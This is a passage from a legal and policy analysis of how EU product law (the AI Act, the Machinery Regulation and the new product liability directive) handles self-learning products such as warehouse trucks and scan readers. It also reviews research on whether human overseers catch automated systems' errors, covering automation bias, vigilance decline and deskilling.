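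The AI-related requirements that the Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028 may not change this, because Article 43 is not among the provisions the European Union told the Commission to reflect. But quality management is among them, and under the AI Act it includes procedures for managing modifications. The truck's maker may therefore need at least an internal process for changes below the threshold.

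### Software updates and the railway precedent

The Commission's *Blue Guide*, a general guide to product law, has its own test. As Schnurr summarises the 2022 edition, a modified product counts as new if three conditions are met: its performance, purpose or type has changed in a way the initial risk assessment did not foresee; the hazard has changed or the risk has increased; and someone supplies the product or puts it into service. Software updates can count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. Even after a substantial modification, the maker need not repeat tests on aspects the change does not affect. For example, if the truck gets a new detector, the maker may need to run new trials with people but does not need to test the forks again.

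The guide is not binding, and its rule on updates assumes that the maker knows what an update does. A maker that retrains a detector has to test the new version before classifying the update as maintenance.

The railway procedure that the European Commission cited in 2020 applies to a wider range of changes, including operational and organisational changes as well as technical ones. It involves an independent body if the change is significant. For railway companies, the procedure is part of a safety management system that the national safety authority supervises.

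A similar rule for warehouses would cover dimmer lamps, dark winter jackets or packing tables moved into a truck's path. None of these modifies the truck, so the tests in the product laws do not cover them. The railway rules also require the proposer to consider recent minor changes together when judging whether a change is significant, so a series of changes can require review even if each one is minor. Neither the AI Act nor the Machinery Regulation expressly provides for such a combined assessment.

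Apart from needing someone to propose the change, the procedure takes safety staff to carry out, and a small warehouse may have none.

### Three changes to the truck

The AI Act's test does not apply directly to the truck because machinery is now in Section B. For comparison, the table shows how the test would apply if the truck's learned parts were high-risk systems under Section A. The table separates two reasons why the truck might detect people less well.

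| Change | New assessment under the AI Act? | New assessment under machinery law? |
|---|---|---|
| The route program finds faster routes within declared limits | No, if the provider assessed and documented the limits | No, because the maker planned the change |
| Detection worsens because lighting and clothing change | No, because nobody has changed the system | No, because nobody has modified the machine |
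| Detection worsens because the detector learns on site | Yes, once compliance suffers, unless the provider planned the change | Only if the danger requires the protective measures in the definition |
| The warehouse retrains the detector | Yes, if the change is unplanned and affects compliance or purpose | Only if the change is unplanned and the danger requires those measures |

The faster routes fall outside both tests even if the maker was wrong to include the packers' passage in the permitted map. That mistake would lie in the original assessment. The truck may then have failed to meet the essential requirements since the day it was sold, and a maker with reason to believe this must correct, withdraw or recall it. The maker must also keep its declaration of conformity up to date. These duties can lead to the same repair as a new assessment, but they depend on the maker learning of the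 problem.

The maker has similar duties when dim lamps and dark jackets cause the detector to miss people. A machine must be safe in conditions that the maker can reasonably foresee, and these include workers wearing winter clothing. The AI Act would also require the provider of a high-risk system to monitor for this decline in detection. Under workplace safety law, the warehouse has to keep its equipment safe for staff, whoever caused the problem.

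A detector that learns on site can get worse too slowly for anyone to notice from one week to the next. Suppose it misses 1 person in 1,000 on the day of sale, and the miss rate then rises by 2% a week. After a year it is

0.001 × 1.02^52 ≈ 0.0028,

or nearly 3 people in 1,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the first two weekly versions, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need about 40 million trials of each. Detecting the difference between the original and the version a year later would take only about 9,000 trials of each.

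The maker should therefore compare every version with the one in the original assessment. It should also state in the documentation the miss rate at which the truck must stop learning. Without that figure, the maker and an authority could disagree about when the detector stopped complying. Machinery law adds another difficulty, because it imposes the duties on the person who "carries out" a substantial modification. When the product drifts gradually, no one carries out the change, although the maker who designed the learning seems the most natural candidate.

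If the warehouse retrains the detector, at least a person has made the change. But the maker may have supplied a retraining tool and assessed its use in advance. Schnurr leaves open a similar case, in which a company changes the scoring weights in recruitment software through the vendor's interface. It is reasonable to ask whether the vendor tested the settings the company chose. If a tool accepts any images at all, the warehouse can use it to train a detector that the truck's maker has never assessed.

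Machinery law leaves a gap for retraining that makes a machine more dangerous but does not call for a new scanner. If the warehouse's retrained version misses more people, but a lower speed limit would make up for it, the warehouse probably does not become the manufacturer, and the original maker can reply that it did not make the change. Workers' protection then depends mostly on workplace safety law.

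A planned change to one product can also make another perform worse. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses the rating to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The first system's provider recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, which makes the ratings more accurate for elderly patients. The ward system may now perform worse because it receives ratings unlike those its provider tested it on. Neither provider has clearly made a substantial modification.

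### What does "unchanged" mean for a product that learns?

The AI Act's grace period for models already on sale ends when their design changes significantly. According to the recital on this period, further units stay exempt "as long as the design of that high-risk AI system remains unchanged".

The recital's word "unchanged" is stricter than the binding article, which refers to "significant changes". But the recital also mentions significant change, so correcting a spelling mistake in a menu should not end the grace period. Whether learning ends it is a harder question.

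Suppose the learning scan reader goes on sale just before the deadline. If its design includes the current threshold, the grace period could end as soon as the threshold moves, perhaps within days. Products that learn would then have almost no grace period. If the design includes only the program's structure and learning method, the product could come to behave quite differently and still stay outside the Act.

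Recital 177 of the original Act supports a middle position, because it treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. On that reading, learning within limits that the provider planned would leave the design unchanged. But a product from before the deadline has never been assessed under the AI Act, so there may be no planned limits to compare its learning with. The scan reader's maker could use its file under the medical device rules, which gives the range of 40 to 60. A maker whose file sets no limits would find it much harder to argue that the original design covers everything the product has learned.

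The grace period also gives makers a reason to postpone improvements. A retrained model that finds more tumours might count as a significant change and bring the product under the Act, while the old model could stay on sale. But liability law gives makers a reason to release safety updates, since they may have to pay for harm that an update would have prevented.

### Who pays for harm from learned behaviour?

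The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 product liability directive for products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. Earlier products remain under the old rules. Some official summaries, such as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, give the original date of 9 December, which a correction changed in May 2026.

An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

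In 2020 the European Commission asked under what conditions a product's learning should prolong its producer's liability. Under the new directive, courts must consider the effect of any ability a product has to keep learning after sale. The truck's maker can hardly argue that it sold a safe truck that later learned a dangerous route, because it sold the truck with the ability to learn such routes.

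The old directive let a maker escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist at the time of sale. The European Union has kept this defence but excluded defects with certain causes within the maker's control, including software, software updates, a lack of updates needed for safety, and substantial modifications. A maker has control if it can supply updates. The truck's maker sends several a year, so it could not rely on the defence if the route program learned something dangerous in its second year.

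If the maker supplies a safety update and the warehouse does not install it, the maker can argue that the missing update was outside its control. It therefore has an interest in a truck that will not start without an urgent repair.

The maker may also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. Under the directive, this includes knowledge that emerges while the product remains within the maker's control, so if researchers discover a weakness in such detectors in 2029, the maker of a truck sold in 2027 may have to act on it.

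Suppose that truck hits a packer. Once the packer has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as route logs. The court must presume a defect if the maker refuses, if the truck breached mandatory rules meant to prevent such injuries, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury. A route that saved forty seconds, as the designers intended, would be hard to call an obvious malfunction. The packer may therefore need another presumption, which applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The packer must still show that a defect, or its causal link with the injury, is likely. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

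A person who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, is liable as a manufacturer. The directive uses product-safety law's definition of a substantial modification where there is one, so the narrow machinery test also affects who pays for harm caused by the warehouse's retraining. If the retraining does not meet the test, the packer could argue that the truck was defective because it accepted an untested detector, or sue the warehouse under national law. Even a substantial modification may not make the warehouse liable as a manufacturer if it keeps the truck for itself, because the directive defines "putting into service" as a first use.

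Compensation covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. A child who loses sleep over a talking bear's stories would have a claim only if the harm was medically recognised. The directive does not cover damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes, so the warehouse cannot claim for a bent rack. The right to compensation generally expires ten years after the product went on the market. Learning does not restart that period unless it amounts to a substantial modification.

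In 2020 the Commission considered strict liability and compulsory insurance for operating AI with particular risks, such as package delivery robots in public spaces, but EU law has no such general scheme. In 2022 it proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims, which would have helped victims obtain evidence about high-risk AI and allowed courts to presume a causal link in some cases. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A packer who wants to sue the warehouse because nobody was watching the supervisor's screen must rely on national law.

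### Does liability encourage makers to design oversight in?

The directive gives makers a reason to prevent accidents through design instead of relying on supervisors. A maker owes a victim full compensation for a defective product even if a third party also contributed to the injury. If the truck was defective because it needed a lower speed limit, the maker still owes the packer the full amount, even if the supervisor who could have pressed the stop button was on the phone. The maker can at most try to recover a share from the warehouse under national law.

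Liability also gives makers a financial reason to control what a product learns, but a weaker one if some victims are never compensated. Suppose an unrestricted route program would cause one serious injury for every 500 trucks over their lifetime, and each injury costs €300,000. The expected cost is €600 per truck. A maker that had to pay for every injury would save money by spending €400 per truck on route limits that prevented them. But if only one victim in three obtained compensation from the maker, its expected cost would fall to €200 per truck, less than the cost of the limits. Accident insurers may make it more likely that the maker pays, because an insurer that has compensated a worker can take over the worker's claim.

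Liability gives a maker reasons both to keep good records and to avoid keeping them. A good log can show that the truck stayed within its limits, but it can also show that the maker ignored a warning. The directive penalises a maker for withholding evidence it has, but does not directly penalise it for failing to create any. Logs therefore need to be mandatory even where liability is strict.

A maker could try to limit its liability by giving up the ability to send updates, since its control might then end at sale. This would be risky for a product that learns, because courts would still consider the product's ability to learn when judging whether it was defective, and the maker would have no quick way to correct what the product had learned.

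## Does human oversight prevent harm in practice?

EU law assumes that trained people with suitable controls can prevent a self-learning product from injuring someone. Research only partly supports this assumption. Overseers catch some of a system's errors but miss many others, and some of their corrections make the result worse.

### Do people catch a system's errors?

The broadest evidence comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, a meta-analysis of 420 papers on people working with generative AI. AI agents searched the literature and extracted the data, and the researchers checked small samples of the agents' work. They express each difference in performance as

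g = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation,

with a correction for small samples. People with AI outperformed people alone by g = 0.53. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination fell short of the better of the two by g = 0.35.

The second result matters more for oversight, because a hospital or warehouse often has to choose between a machine with an overseer and the same machine without one. The researchers' earlier meta-analysis, from 2024, covered mostly older kinds of AI. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), it found that combining people and AI produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone where people were stronger, and a loss of 0.54 relative to the AI alone where the AI was stronger. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports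 that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023.

These averages are a rough guide to any particular product. The experiments covered many kinds of joint work, not only supervision, and mostly measured ordinary performance. An overseer who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if they prevent a rare fatal error.

Experiments on automation bias test more directly whether people accept wrong advice. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. The EDPS reports that accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, even among experienced radiologists.

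*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports on medical experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 assessments with AI advice, they moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to the AI's side. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in 38. Those 38 cases are about 7% of all the assessments, but the rate was higher among assessments with wrong advice, because the total includes those in which the AI was right.

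People also reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares participants from the US Military Academy with members of the public on an identification task. The rate of automation bias was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other, and both groups dismissed correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The harm this causes depends on the product. A supervisor who needlessly stops a truck delays some pallets, while a radiologist who dismisses a correct mark may miss a tumour.

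The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. An interface that lets users accept an output with one click but requires a written reason to reject it may therefore weaken the oversight it is meant to document.

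Overseers may also not want to correct an error. The Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions, using one AI system designed to reduce bias and one that was not. According to the EDPS, the professionals were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

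### Can people keep watching a reliable machine?

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out the irony that a company installs a machine because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its work. If the machine seldom fails, the operator also has little to do and gets little practice in responding to failures.

Psychologists use the term "vigilance decrement" to mean that people detect fewer signals as a long watch goes on. Some critics, including Hancock, argue that artificial laboratory tasks produce this decline. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review of the research, acknowledges the criticism but cites similar declines in surveillance, military monitoring and realistic studies of automated driving.

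Much of the recent evidence comes from cars, because many can now steer and control their speed while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports two simulator studies with 45 drivers in total. Each person drove the same city commute five times, with a day or two between drives. Cameras tracked their gaze, and the car warned them if they looked away from the road for ten seconds in any thirty, or for more than five seconds at a time, long enough to travel almost 70 metres at 50 km/h.

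In the second study, the system sometimes reached a limit and asked the driver to take over. These requests kept drivers more attentive and improved their interventions. In both studies the system also failed without warning while the display still showed it as active. Nkusi and colleagues call the drivers' responses to these failures alarming, and they doubt that current gaze monitoring is enough to keep such systems safe in cities over the long term.

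Field studies show how drivers adapt to the monitoring itself. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024) describes two that this American road-safety institute ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the first, 29 people drove a Volvo for four weeks. They ate, groomed themselves or used electronic devices more often with the automation on than off.

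In the second, 14 people new to Tesla's Autopilot drove just over 12,000 miles with it and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of first reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%. The drivers had learned to nudge the wheel in time, but they looked away from the road more often around the alerts, so the fall in escalated warnings did not mean that supervision was improving. A warehouse supervisor who must press a button every ten minutes to confirm their presence could likewise learn to press it on time while paying less attention.

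The IIHS also studied crashes involving BMW and Nissan vehicles with partial automation. It found no safety benefit beyond that of features such as automatic emergency braking, which do not depend on a watchful driver. These were older vehicles, and the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) cautions that researchers had largely studied the earliest systems. But the Munich simulator used gaze monitoring that followed current UN rules, and drivers still responded badly to failures.

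Unlike a driver, a truck supervisor watches many machines, sits away from the danger and, under the machinery rules, does not have to watch continuously. The driving studies are therefore stronger evidence against relying on someone to notice a sudden failure than against having someone review routes once a day.

### Do overseers keep their skills?

To correct a machine, an overseer must be able to judge the task without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that doctors lose skill after exposure to AI (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025). That study concerned colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

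In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopy, but they continued to do some examinations without it. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises the results of the unassisted examinations. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 unassisted examinations in the three months after. The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

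The study was observational, and the patients in the two periods differed in sex and in their use of sedation. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for these differences, but other differences may remain. They also did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can affect how much the doctors find.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it and finally without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

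| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was the inexperienced doctors' improvement while they used the AI. The result is reassuring, but it does not rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland.

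Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations when researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. But an overseer usually keeps working with the machine, so the Polish conditions resemble oversight more closely. If a radiologist loses the habit of searching areas the scan reader hasn't marked, regaining it after the hospital stops using the reader would not improve oversight while the reader is in use.

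### Do explanations, training, alarms or lighter workloads help?

Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI improved people's performance more when it gave an explanation. But in a 2021 experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose treatments less accurately when they received wrong advice about antidepressants with easily understood explanations. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

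These findings are compatible, because an explanation can improve average performance and still make errors harder to catch. Suppose a program is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. A reviewer accepts 80% of its correct outputs and 50% of its wrong ones, and finds the right answer after rejecting a wrong output. That gives 720 + 50 = 770 correct decisions. With persuasive explanations, the reviewer accepts 95% of the correct outputs and 70% of the wrong ones, which gives 855 + 30 = 885 correct decisions. The total is higher, but the reviewer catches 30 errors instead of 50, and both totals are below the 900 correct decisions the program would have made alone.

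General warnings about automation bias seem to achieve little. A 2010 review found that the bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to check the system. Letting supervisors experience failures looks more promising. The EDPS cites research in which exposure to failures during training reduced automation bias, and the drivers in Munich supervised better after they had experienced the system's limits. A supervisor could practise with recordings of people whom the truck's detector missed.

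Warnings about a particular output can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians assessed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Three pieces of advice contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The intervention combined a reminder of ChatGPT's general accuracy with a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which the researchers calculated from evaluations by three other language models. Physicians who received both scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The method depends on the other models detecting the error, so it would help less with mistakes that all the models share.

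An alarm is useful only if its warnings are right often enough that people keep responding. Suppose 1 in 10,000 truck journeys is dangerous, and an alarm catches 90% of those but also goes off on 1% of the safe ones. In a million journeys it gives 90 justified warnings and 9,999 false ones. Because only about one warning in 112 is justified, it is reasonable for a supervisor to learn from experience to ignore the alarm.

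An alarm could instead sound when the overseer's attention lapses. But *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*, a review of ways to detect such lapses among controllers, finds that air traffic control still has few systems that also act on them. It is also unclear which response would restore attention without disrupting the work.

The evidence on workload supports giving overseers more time, though it does not show how many trucks one person can supervise. In the tumour-cell experiment, experts under time pressure accepted wrong advice no more often, but when they did, their estimates were further from the truth. Giving overseers an active role may also help. An IIHS survey, *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, found that drivers whose cars let them steer a little without switching the automation off were 40%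 to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. The survey relied on drivers' own statements. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but stress that this does not establish a cause.

### Can a duty of oversight do harm?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Many of these let officials use an algorithm on condition that a person can correct it. Green concludes from earlier experiments and field studies that people cannot do this reliably. If so, the condition makes a faulty algorithm acceptable without making it safer, and the official who failed to correct it becomes an easy target for blame.

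Some of his examples come from policing and the courts. Police in London judged computer-generated face matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overrode risk-assessment software, frequently to detain people it had recommended for release. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed risk scores in sentencing as long as judges kept their discretion. Green objects that the court relied on judges to correct the tool's errors and biases, although judges often use that discretion in punitive and racially biased ways.

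He would require public bodies to justify the algorithm before using it, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and obtain approval after public review. He says an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm that would be acceptable only if people constantly overruled it.

The argument is strongest where a law accepts oversight in place of a sound system. The AI Act does not formally do this, because it also requires safe design and accuracy. But it sets no minimum standard for how well oversight must work, so a notified body could be reassured by a supervisor who catches almost nothing.

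Green also uses "human oversight" more narrowly than EU product law does, to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a particular prediction or decision. His evidence therefore counts against relying on a radiologist as the last safeguard for each scan, but has little bearing on an engineer who limits a truck's speed or an approver who refuses a bad update. His claim that people cannot oversee algorithms reliably is also too general. He mentions an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Pennsylvania in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors, and the 2024 meta-analysis found gains where people were better at the task than the AI. The truck supervisor may have that advantage over the route program near the packing tables, because the supervisor knows that packers step backwards and the program lacks that information.

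*Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than overseers who had one. An employer might still hold those without such a choice responsible. The EDPS warns against such scapegoating and recommends that investigators of a missed alert ask why the system produced more alerts than the controller could handle.

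### When can oversight work?

The EDPS's four conditions for effective oversight come from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024). In that paper, an overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power (the ability to change the outcome), epistemic access (the relevant knowledge), self-control and fitting intentions. The EDPS lists the authority to override the system instead of self-control. This matters for products that people must watch for hours, because a supervisor with full authority may still be too tired or distracted to use it.

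Cases that the EDPS describes show how each condition can fail.

| Condition | Case | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Polish job centres, 2014–2019 | Some managers discouraged or prohibited advisers from overriding the algorithm |
| Epistemic access | Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–2019 | Pilots had too little information and training to deal with an automatic system that pushed the nose down |
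| Self-control | Uber test car, 2018 | The safety driver was watching a television show when the car killed a pedestrian |
| Fitting intentions | Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, 2016–2019 | Staff had targets that rewarded the number of debt notices over their accuracy |

The conditions are hard to meet. The truck's supervisor, for example, has the causal power to change a route that has been dangerous all week, but not to prevent a sudden collision.

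This partly answers Green. It explains why oversight failed in many of his examples and what an organisation would have to change, but it does not show that organisations can meet all four conditions at a reasonable cost. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops, suggests that more satisfying work could make fitting intentions more likely. That is plausible, but it does not establish that such overseers catch more errors.

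The EDPS accepts much of Green's criticism and also recommends institutional review, such as public evaluation and approval before use. It differs mainly in emphasis, because it gives organisations detailed advice on improving live oversight. It also wants standard measures of whether overseers detect and correct errors.

### What if the machine changes?

An update can make an overseer's experience of a machine outdated. Oversight may then get worse even though the machine itself has improved.

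Suppose the scan-reading software makes 200 errors in 10,000 scans, 150 of them on dense tissue. The radiologist knows this and checks those scans carefully, catching 80% of the errors on dense tissue but only 20% of the others. That leaves 30 + 40 = 70 errors. A new version makes only 150 errors, 30 on dense tissue and 120 elsewhere. If the radiologist keeps checking the same way, 6 + 96 = 102 errors remain, so patients are worse off even though the software makes fewer errors.

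Researchers have studied this kind of problem in teams of people and AI. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) cites earlier work on updates and "the performance/compatibility tradeoff". Compatibility here means how well a new version fits what its users have learned to expect. The radiologist could avoid the problem by learning where the new version fails before relying on it. This is possible when updates are occasional, but much harder if the scan reader's threshold moves every week, because there is no obvious moment to retrain the radiologist.

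None of the experiments described here tests whether people can oversee a product that keeps learning while they use it. The Volvo study comes closest, because the cars received two software updates during three years of data collection. Drivers in the first two groups were more distracted in the second half of their month with the car, while those who drove after both updates were about equally distracted throughout. But the researchers had also begun to recruit people who drove a lot on motorways, so they could not attribute the difference to the software. The updates also came from the manufacturer, and each group drove with only one version.

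The other findings probably apply in part to self-learning products. Automation bias and inattention do not depend on whether a machine has stopped learning, and a product that improves with use may encourage trust while its failures become rarer and less familiar. But visible changes might also keep the overseer more alert, as the takeover requests did for the drivers in Munich. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would have to follow the same overseers through several changes to a product and compare them with others supervising an unchanged one.

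## Which oversight requirements could sector laws impose next?

The European Commission will probably have to write oversight rules for learning machines before anyone has run such an experiment. In July 2026, legislators decided that the AI Act's high-risk requirements would not apply directly to machinery, and told the Commission to add corresponding requirements to machinery law. For toys, lifts, medical devices and other products in Section A, the Commission must identify where the sector law already protects people as well as the AI Act does. Both tasks involve comparing oversight rules, which has no agreed method.

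### How machinery moved to Section B

The Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not change the Machinery Regulation, according to the *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy. The department examined the amendment because Northern Ireland applies EU machinery law. The Commission published a supporting analysis of its proposal instead of a full impact assessment. That analysis presumably did not cover the amendment, which entered the text later. In 2021, by contrast, the Commission had compared four options for machinery.

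In the final text, the European Union moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B and required the Commission to adopt delegated acts adding requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III. The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14 on human oversight, and its duties on quality management (Article 17), keeping logs (Article 19), monitoring after sale (Article 72) and reporting serious incidents (Article 73). They must apply by 2 August 2028.

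This mandate gives the Commission some freedom to adapt the wording to machines, since its rules must reflect the "relevant" requirements and ensure a level of protection "consistent with" the AI Act. Parliament and Council have two months to object, which either can extend by another two, but they cannot amend the text. If they found the oversight rules too weak, they would have to either accept them or object and leave machinery without any until the Commission tried again. To allow for the full four months, the Commission would have to send them the act by about the start of April 2028.

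IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* mentions plans for a separate request to the standards bodies on AI-enabled machinery, but no draft seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The Commission's existing request for machinery standards already covers safety functions with self-evolving behaviour.

Until machinery has its own AI standards, makers can use those written for the AI Act. A high-risk system that follows a cited AI Act standard is presumed to meet the requirements of the Machinery Regulation's Annex III "as regards high-risk AI systems". This presumption has little effect for now, because Annex III has no requirements specifically for high-risk AI, and the only standard cited by late October covers quality management, which Annex III does not require.

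Existing machinery standards will not fill the gap either. In April, the European Commission told its expert group that a review of around 670 of them was nearly complete. CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* (2026), a summary by an association of construction equipment makers, says the review covers only new or changed requirements, including those on AI-based safety functions and autonomous behaviour. If a standard does not cover these requirements, the Commission will cite it with restrictions. The warehouse truck's maker could therefore rely on a cited standard for the forks but might have to demonstrate the detector's safety itself.

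### Which machines will the new requirements cover?

The delegated acts can cover only AI that is high-risk under the AI Act, a status that depends on compulsory third-party assessment. That condition also covers machines whose maker could avoid a notified body by following harmonised standards. Still, the UK government expects relatively few machines to qualify at present, according to the Department for the Economy. The warehouse truck would not qualify under the narrow reading of "self-evolving".

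The Commission could cover more machines by extending the list in Annex I to the Machinery Regulation. If it added driverless trucks, their detectors would become high-risk. It has commissioned a study of accident data that may support such changes, but the data mostly concern workplace accidents, and national records are inconsistent and contain little detail. Manufacturers and member states also want the study to establish whether the machine itself caused each accident.

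Accident data are a poor guide to the risks of learning machines because few are in use, and a report that a truck struck a worker may not mention that its route program had changed the week before. If the Commission waits for a clear pattern, the list will lag years behind the technology. It could instead rely on the listing condition for technologies whose risks are hard to assess.

### The dispute over moving machinery

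Machinery makers mainly complained about having to follow two laws for one product. Businesses at two roundtables in Belfast raised the same problem. EUROGIP explains that, in principle, a maker will no longer need separate conformity assessments for an AI safety component and the complete machine. This should save the truck's maker some work.

But the AI Act already let makers combine much of their risk and quality management with sector procedures. In recital 37 of the Omnibus, the legislators write that the Act complements product laws "without duplicating them", but in recital 42 they justify moving machinery to sector law by the risk of overlaps. The move may therefore save makers less than their complaints suggest, and there seems to be no official estimate of the saving.

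The European Trade Union Confederation fears that simplifying the AI rules will make workers less safe. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, describe a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record of why. They warn of a two-year limbo and a "watered-down version" of the safeguards. They also argue that standards can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create one. They want the Commission to act well before August 2028 and publish a timetable with milestones.

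The two-year gap would exist even if machinery had stayed in Section A, because the Omnibus postponed the high-risk requirements for all Section A products to the same date, August 2028. The Machinery Regulation has its own rules on self-evolving behaviour, which apply from January 2027, though they might not cover a forklift with a frozen braking model. Ståhl and Romani also overlook these rules when they write that the regulation contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations.

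Their concern is better founded for the period after August 2028. The deadline for toys and medical devices concerns only exemptions, so if the Commission misses it, the AI Act's requirements apply in full. If the Commission misses the deadline for machinery, no AI Act requirements apply instead. The move could still benefit workers, because machinery law has no grace period for existing models. New trucks of a model first sold in 2027 would have to meet any new requirements that cover them, unless the Commission adds a transition period.

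*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), a legal scholar's comment on the Omnibus, makes the opposite criticism, that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems. It calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that Brussels only bought itself more time. This describes the postponed deadlines well but fits machinery less well, because the Commission, rather than the AI Act, will now determine what a machine's maker must do. The Commission has not yet published those rules, so makers have so far gained little except time.

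### What is missing from machinery law

The table compares the AI Act's duties with current machinery law. Some of the machinery provisions are in the regulation's articles, not in Annex III.

| AI Act | What machinery law already requires | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers can understand the system's limits and monitor it | A complete view of a driverless machine's operation; general instructions and warnings | Partial: no specific duty to explain where a learned part performs worse |
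| Overseers stay aware of automation bias | No long periods of concentrated monitoring | Large: no rule on excessive trust |
| Overseers can interpret the output | Self-evolving machines announce planned actions to operators | Partial: frozen models may be exempt |
| Overseers can disregard, override or reverse the output | It must always be possible to correct a self-evolving machine | Partial: the supervisory function allows no corrections |
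| Overseers can intervene or stop the system safely | Stop controls, including a remote stop for driverless machines | Small |
| Events are logged and the logs kept | Five years for safety-software versions; one year for safety decisions of self-evolving machines | Partial: route choices may go unrecorded |
| Provider has a quality management system | Needed only if the maker chooses an assessment procedure based on it | Large |
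| Provider monitors performance after sale | Sample tests where risks justify them; correction of unsafe machines | Large: no plan for collecting performance data |
| Provider reports serious incidents | Maker informs authorities if a machine presents a risk | Partial: no separate duty to report AI incidents |

Copying Article 14 into Annex III would mainly help against automation bias. To help people oversee the learning itself, the Commission would do better to build on the existing duty to make correction possible. It could require that whoever notices a dangerous route can also suspend the learning that produced it, without waiting for a technician.

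The Commission should be careful not to replace machinery law's longer retention periods for logs with the AI Act's six-month minimum. It would also make sense to extend logging to learned choices outside the safety functions. In the forklift example, investigators would also need access to the logs, and neither law gives a worker's safety representative a direct right to them.

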